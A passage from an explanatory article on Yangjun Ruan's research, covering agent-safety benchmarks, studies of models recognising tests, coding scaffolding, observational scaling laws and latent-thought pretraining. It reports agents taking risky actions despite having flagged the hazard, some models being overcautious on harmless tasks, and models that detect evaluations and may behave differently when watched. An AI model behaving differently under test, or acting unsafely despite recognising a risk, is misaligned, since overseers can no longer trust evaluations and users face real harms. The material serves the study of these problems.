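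The gap between identifying and avoiding risks did not shrink in more capable models. Its rank correlation with general ability, measured by user votes on Chatbot Arena, was −0.06. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did no better than its general ability would suggest. Tang and colleagues did not establish a cause, but they suspect that developers do most safety training on conversations and that this training carries over poorly to tool use.

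The team chose situations in which some agent had already done something risky, so 13.3% is not the general rate of safe behaviour. In the original runs, which also used cases chosen for their dangers, 44% of transcripts contained no risky action. All 328 test cases are risky, so a model that called everything risky would get full marks on the first two tests. The near-perfect knowledge scores may therefore partly reflect a tendency to say yes. The strict pass mark wasn't the main reason agents failed the execution test, because their average safety scores were between 0.8 and 1.4 out of 3.

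The proposed remedy uses these gaps. Before each action, a "verifier" judges whether the action is risky. If it is, the verifier sends the agent a criticism, and the agent tries again. The verifier is the same language model as the agent, since the model is better at identifying a risk than at avoiding it. An "abstractor" first turns the transcript into a general description, because the model is better at judging risk from such a description than from the transcript itself.

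In one case, a user wanted a record of cryptocurrency trades sent to an accountant, but the contact file listed three addresses. With the verifier alone, GPT-4o mini corrected the dates in the record and sent it without checking the address. With the abstractor added, the description included the fact that the agent had not asked the user to confirm anything, and the agent then asked before sending.

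The table gives pass rates (in %) for seven of the models. The last two columns show results from execution tests with detailed safety guidelines in the prompt, and with the verifier and abstractor.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | With safety prompt | With verifier and abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7 | 88.4 | 18.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5 | 77.1 | 25.6 | 50.0 | 72.6 |
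| GPT-4 | 99.4 | 60.4 | 18.6 | 49.1 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | 81.1 | 9.1 | 53.6 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 82.0 | 8.5 | 26.8 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 88.4 | 15.6 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8 | 78.4 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 45.4 |

Across the eight models the team tested with the remedy, the average pass rate rose from 14.0% to 69.3%. The share of failed runs therefore fell from 86% to 31%, a reduction of nearly two thirds. The paper reports a 55.3% reduction in risky actions, but that figure is the change in percentage points. The safety prompt alone raised the average pass rate to 45%, which accounted for more than half of the total improvement. One round of criticism gave most of the verifier's benefit, so the extra computation is modest. Helpfulness scores stayed close to those with the safety prompt. The tests included no harmless cases, so they don't measure how often the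 verifier would block a safe action.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that the gap has narrowed in some models and not in others. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard. One instruction was to put everything that needs to stay cold in a fridge, when one item was a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge was for reagents only. The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of cases when asked in chat what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), whose rates rose by 65 percentage points on average. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable increase. This weakens the argument that better models don't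 narrow the gap, although Alt's comparison differs from Tang and colleagues'. Alt did include harmless versions of each task, and the safest models were sometimes overcautious on them.

*AURA-Eval* (2026) offers some support for making agents stop and judge a risk. Agents in its tests acted more safely when they explicitly weighed the danger in their reasoning. When a request had no safe solution, leading closed models most often suggested an alternative, while open-weight models were more likely to carry out the request.

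### Whether models recognise a test

All of these results come from simulations, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how recognisable tests are. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of tests and real conversations and asked whether each came from a test. The model labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from each type of conventional test, including coding problems, as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions.

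Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

It is less clear whether this changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which making a model more or less aware of a test changed its behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. In open-weight reasoning models, adding or removing explicit remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that the term covers several separate abilities, and that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which one the researchers measured.

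If models behave better when they suspect a test, the poor results in Tang and colleagues' execution tests understate the danger. Good results are a bigger problem, because a newer model that passes may be safer or may only be better at recognising the test.

Researchers can make simulations harder to recognise. In early versions of Alt's benchmark, models often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks first. Williams and colleagues improved the simulated tools, using the same basic idea as ToolEmu. They gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A second model then compared real and simulated runs side by side. It picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked these aids and 49.5%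 of the time when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So a language model can imitate tools convincingly, but in this case it needed records that outside researchers usually don't have.

### Agents with less scaffolding

At Stanford, Ruan also worked on how to build agents. Programmers usually surround the model with scaffolding: search tools, memory and fixed procedures for gathering information a little at a time. *Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of this scaffolding a model needs if it can read everything at once, which for software repairs means the project's whole code.

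They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 Python projects, with automatic checks of whether a repair works. Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in 2 million tokens, or pieces of text, which was enough for only 21% of the cases. Removing comments, documentation and test files raised this to 85%. For the rest, the model used the folder structure and the bug report to rank files by relevance, and the team included as many as would fit. The model then repeated the relevant code, reasoned step by step and wrote the repair, all in a single call. Asking for step-by-step reasoning mattered most, and without it the success rate on a sample of 100 cases fell from 32% to 9%.

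In a second version, Gemini 1.5 Pro's only task was to choose six files, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was better at coding but could read less, wrote the repair. The table compares the percentage of bugs fixed by both versions and by two scaffolded systems, Agentless and CodeAct. In the last row, the scaffolded systems used only Claude.

| Model | Code in context | Agentless | CodeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
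| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.0 | 32.0 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.6 | 45.2 | 58.0 |

With the same Gemini model, the simple approach performed best, partly because scaffolding built for one model may not suit another. Agentless fixed only 11% of the bugs with Gemini 1.5 Pro until the team adapted it. With Claude, CodeAct's tools were clearly better. The simple approach also used some scaffolding taken from Agentless, generating eight repairs per bug and choosing among them with tests and a vote. It cost about $2.60 per bug, compared with $0.25 for Agentless and $0.87 for CodeAct, though storing the processed code between questions could reduce its cost to about $0.73.

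These scores date from May 2025 and are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026, when the leading models are several generations newer. Jiang and colleagues suggested that longer contexts and lower prices might lead to simpler agents, but coding agents have kept their tools. Williams and colleagues write that a typical run can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which change files or contact other systems. An agent can read the whole project in advance instead of searching through it, but it still needs tools to change files or contact other systems.

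Ruan also co-authored *APPL* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2024), which presents a programming language that lets developers write prompts inside Python functions and runs independent model calls in parallel. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in 2025.

### Co-authors

The bibliography *Yangjun Ruan* on csauthors.net has 18 entries from 2019 to 2025, three of which are second versions of the same paper. Adding the calibration workshop paper, which it omits, gives 16 distinct papers. Maddison co-authored nine of them, Hashimoto five and Ba two. Maddison's nine run from the compression paper of 2021 to the risk-knowledge paper of 2025, so that collaboration continued through the change of subject and the Stanford visit. Maddison and Hashimoto both co-authored ToolEmu, BoLT and the paper on observational scaling laws. Ba's two are the calibration paper and ToolEmu, the only paper with all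 three advisers.

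## Scaling laws, learning from limited data and the move to industry, 2024 to 2026

Ruan's main papers of 2024 and 2025 are about scaling language models. Developers had improved these models largely by training them with more computation and more text, which raised the practical questions of what larger models would be able to do and how to keep improving them once new text ran short. On a homepage archived in December 2025, Ruan describes their research focus as new ways of scaling language models and agents when data is limited.

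### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data or training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, commonly estimated as $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. To fit a scaling law, researchers normally train a series of models that differ only in scale, which few can afford. Models in a public family, such as Llama 2, share a design and a training method, but a family usually has only three to five sizes, too few to fit a reliable curve.

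Pooling the families doesn't work directly, because some get much more out of their compute than others. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took about 17 times as much compute as the 2.7-billion-parameter phi-2. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, BLOOM scored 31% and phi-2 58%. (Phi-2 learned partly from text that other models had written, and the estimate leaves out the compute for writing it.)

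Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided the problem by using benchmark scores in place of compute. Their method, a spotlight at NeurIPS, needs no new training. It rests on three equations:

$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^\top S_m$$

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

$$\sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^\top S_m + \alpha$$

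In the first, $B_{i,m}$ is the error of model $m$ on standard benchmark $i$, and $S_m$ is a short list of capability scores for that model. Each error is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights $\gamma_i$.

In the second equation, the capability scores of a single family $f$ change linearly with the logarithm of compute, so multiplying compute by ten always adds the same amount of capability. $\theta_f$ is the family's efficiency in turning compute into capability, and $\nu_f$ is its starting level.

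The third equation links a model's capability to its error $E_m$ on the harder task being predicted. The weights $\beta$ and the constant $\alpha$ are specific to the task but the same for every family. $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because of this curve, steady gains in capability can look like a sudden jump in accuracy. If a model's combined capability on a task rises in equal steps from −4 to −2, 0 and 2, its accuracy goes from 2% to 12%, 50% and 88%.

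To test the first equation, Ruan and the others collected the scores of 77 base models, which have only been pretrained, from 21 families. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores on which the models differ most. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The first is close to an overall average, the second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. The results also supported the second equation, since log-compute explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component within a family.

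As a harder test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then used it to predict the results of the other 30. They chose tasks that a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and others had called "emergent", meaning that small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly succeed, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. With this many models, accuracy rose along smooth curves instead of jumping, and the weaker models' results were often sufficient to predict where it would start to rise sharply. Predictions from compute or parameter count were much worse.

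Many of the 47 weaker models could already do the arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, so the team made that test stricter. They cut the compute limit to a quarter of its earlier value and removed GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from the input benchmarks. The predictions still held. Predictions for transliteration into the phonetic alphabet were less exact, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks tests anything similar.

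The method also works for commercial models whose training compute is secret, as long as their benchmark scores are public. On AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of multi-step tasks for LM agents, the team held out the top tenth of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. A law fitted to weaker models accurately predicted the held-out models' scores and gave programming ability a large weight. The result is encouraging, but so few held-out models can't show how often such forecasts would fail.

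Another use is to check whether a new technique will still help stronger models. The team fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with plain prompts and another to scores with chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning first. The gap between the curves grew as models became more capable. Taking a vote among five chain-of-thought answers added a further gain that grew more slowly. Twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, while even 20 models picked at random gave much worse ones.

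The best evidence for the method comes from predictions the team could not have adjusted afterwards. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which is far larger than most of the original models. The forecasts were accurate for the emergent tasks. They were somewhat off for GSM8K with plain prompts, but still better than forecasts based on compute.

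Even these forecasts started from the new models' scores on the standard benchmarks. The method uses a model's results on easy tests to predict its results on hard ones, so the model must already be trained. A July 2024 revision of the paper made this clearer. The method therefore can't replace ordinary scaling laws in planning pretraining, for example in deciding how large a model to train on a given amount of text.

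The paper gives other limits. If benchmark questions have leaked into a model's training text, its capability scores will be too high, and so will the forecast. Models in the same family may also differ in efficiency, which the second equation does not account for. The tests mostly used simple prompting and did not cover fine-tuning or heavy computation when answering, both of which have since become more important. GPT-4 already scored 95% on HellaSwag, one of the input benchmarks, so a forecast for current models would need harder ones.

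In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) later questioned whether the capability scores have construct validity, meaning that they measure the abilities they are meant to measure. Kearns argues that the main component is largely a stand-in for model size, and that observational scaling laws fit the particular benchmarks too closely because they make no allowance for measurement error. In Kearns's alternative, a language model's size influences its capabilities, which in turn influence its scores, with some error in the scores. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard, the alternative predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

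The method requires capability to rise with compute, so the link to size is not a fault in itself. The three components together must also contain more than size, because they predicted much better than parameter counts did. But the criticism is a good reason not to read the components as distinct mental abilities such as "reasoning". The result on unfamiliar benchmarks is a bigger problem for the method, since it suggests that the same kind of data could have produced better forecasts. The two findings are compatible, though, because Kearns held out benchmarks and Ruan and colleagues' main tests held out stronger models.

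### Learning from latent thoughts

Pretraining compute has grown much faster than the supply of human-written text. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to learn more from each page. They treat a text as the compressed result of a longer process of thinking. Writers leave out background knowledge and intermediate steps, which a careful reader fills in. For example, one web page in their training data explains principal component analysis and tells the reader to centre the data first, but hardly explains why. The thought that a language model supplied for this passage adds that, without centring, the variances would partly reflect the average of the data and give misleading components.

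The text is the data $X$, and the thought behind it is a latent variable $Z$. Ruan's compression work used the same kind of model, but here $Z$ is ordinary language, so an existing language model can generate it. The team split each document into chunks of about eight sentences. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, to generate the missing knowledge and reasoning for each chunk, giving it that chunk and the three before it.

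A coin flip then decided whether the thought went before or after its chunk in the training text. When the thought comes first, the model learns to generate the thought and then the text, which means learning the joint distribution $p(Z, X)$. When it comes second, the model learns $q(Z \mid X)$, inferring the thought from the text. Special markers separate thoughts from text, and training is otherwise ordinary next-token prediction.

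The test used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters that had no special training in mathematics. The team continued its pretraining on 480 million unique tokens of mathematical web pages. Each method had a budget of 8 billion training tokens, so the raw text alone had to repeat about 16 times. These are the accuracies (in %) on MATH, a set of competition problems, on GSM8K, and on the science and mathematics part of MMLU:

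| Training text | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 | 27.3 |
| Raw text, all fresh | 11.2 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| Paraphrases | 11.1 | 12.4 | 31.4 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 | 34.5 |
| Latent thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 | 35.9 |

Latent thoughts did better than fresh text, even though the fresh-text model was trained on about 17 times as much unique material. But GPT-4o-mini is far better at mathematics than TinyLlama, and training on its thoughts transfers some of that ability. The rise from 5.7% to 25.4% therefore reflects both the method and GPT-4o-mini's ability. The paraphrases with reasoning are a fairer baseline, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too, and slightly more of them. Latent thoughts beat that baseline by 6 points on MATH and 12.5 on GSM8K.

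Two further experiments suggest that keeping thoughts separate from text helps. When the team mixed the thoughts with unrelated chunks of raw text, accuracy fell to 22.4% on MATH and 20.2% on GSM8K. When they left training unchanged but had the model reason in plain text without the markers during the test, it scored 20.3% on MATH and 23.0% on GSM8K.

### Bootstrapping without a teacher

If another model writes the thoughts, its ability limits what the student can learn. BoLT, short for Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts, has the model write its own:

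1. Train the base model on a small amount of text with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, so that it learns how to infer them.
2. Have the model write several candidate thoughts, normally four, for each chunk of a larger collection.
3. Give each candidate $Z_k$ the weight $w_k = p(Z_k, X)/q(Z_k \mid X)$.
4. Keep one candidate, chosen at random in proportion to the weights.
5. Train a model on the text and the thoughts it kept, and return to step 2 with the new model.

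If two candidate thoughts have weights 0.8 and 0.2, BoLT keeps the first with probability 0.8 and otherwise keeps the second. A thought gets a higher weight if it is plausible in itself and makes the text easier to predict. The importance-weighted bound in Ruan's 2021 compressor uses the same kind of weights.

In BoLT, a model can improve by training on its own output because steps 3 and 4 select thoughts that come, on average, from a better distribution than the model's first guesses.

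In the main experiment, Ruan and colleagues used 240 million tokens for step 1 and a separate, fixed set of 1.92 billion for the later rounds. They restarted from the original TinyLlama every time, so a gain from one round to the next had to come from better thoughts. MATH accuracy rose for three rounds when the prompt contained a few worked examples (few-shot prompting), and for four when the team first fine-tuned each model on MATH's training problems. The models also beat versions trained on raw text alone. When the team increased the number of candidates from one to two, four and eight, MATH accuracy improved each time.

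In a second experiment, closer to how a developer might use the method, the model was trained on new text at each stage, starting with 960 million tokens and ending with 3.84 billion. Using the latest model to write the thoughts worked better than keeping an earlier one, and the difference grew over the stages.

Few-shot scores on GSM8K fell over the rounds, although they stayed above those of the raw-text models. The decline disappeared after fine-tuning. The team suggested that training on so much mathematical text had weakened the models' grasp of everyday language, which they need to understand word problems. The models also tended to get worse at predicting general web text, which supports this explanation. The team could not rule out that repeated training on a model's own output amplifies its biases.

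The self-improvement still depended at the start on a teacher, GPT-4o-mini, which generated about 550 million tokens of thoughts for step 1. But that step covered only an eighth as much source text as the main collection, and the teacher generated no thoughts for the later rounds, so it can't account for the third round's improvement over the second.

A more practical concern is the computation needed to write the thoughts. The comparison with raw text equalized the number of training tokens but did not count this computation. The thoughts were about 2.4 times as long as the text, and the model wrote four candidates for each chunk, so in every round it wrote nearly ten tokens for each token of source text. BoLT therefore makes most sense when text is scarcer than compute. Ruan and colleagues point out, however, that separate, loosely connected machines can write the thoughts, whereas pretraining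 needs a centralized cluster.

The experiments are also small. The team calls them a proof of concept, limited by its budget to a model of about a billion parameters and mostly mathematical text. In earlier trials at an even smaller scale, few-shot gains stopped after two rounds. The team speculates that larger models might improve for longer, but these experiments can't confirm that or show whether the method works as well on general text.

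### Choosing a data mixture

MixMin, on which Ruan was the third of five authors, deals with how much text to take from each source. The obvious approach is to train a model on every mixture worth trying, which quickly becomes expensive as the number of sources grows. Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025), in *MixMin*, instead train one small model $\hat f_p$ per source and blend their predictions. They look for the weights $\lambda_p$ that make the blend fit a sample $D_t$ of the target task best:

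$$\min_{\lambda}\ \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t} L\Big(\sum_p \lambda_p \hat f_p(x),\, y\Big)$$

The weights then become the proportions of the training data. The problem is convex, so a gradient method cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Thudi and colleagues proved that the shortcut is exact for ideal models if there is no covariate shift between the sources. For a 410-million-parameter language model, finding the mixture took 0.15% of the training run's compute and improved the loss on four target tasks by 1–5%. Mixtures found with a 160-million-parameter model also worked for the larger one, though that is a narrow range of sizes. The paper appeared at ICML in 2025.

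### The move to industry

Ruan's homepage, as archived in December 2025, still described them as a PhD student at Toronto and a visiting scholar at Stanford, and said they were looking for a job in industry. The site's publication list, archived in February 2026, included no thesis and no 2026 papers. It is therefore unclear whether Ruan has finished the PhD.

By May 2026, Ruan's profile on X read "Creating @thinkymachines", according to a copy on an aggregator site. The account belongs to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI research and product company that builds its own models and tools for customizing them. Ruan has probably joined the company, but the profile doesn't include a job title or start date, and the company's description of itself doesn't list any staff. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the company released its first open-weight model in July 2026, with 975 billion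 parameters, 41 billion of them active at a time.
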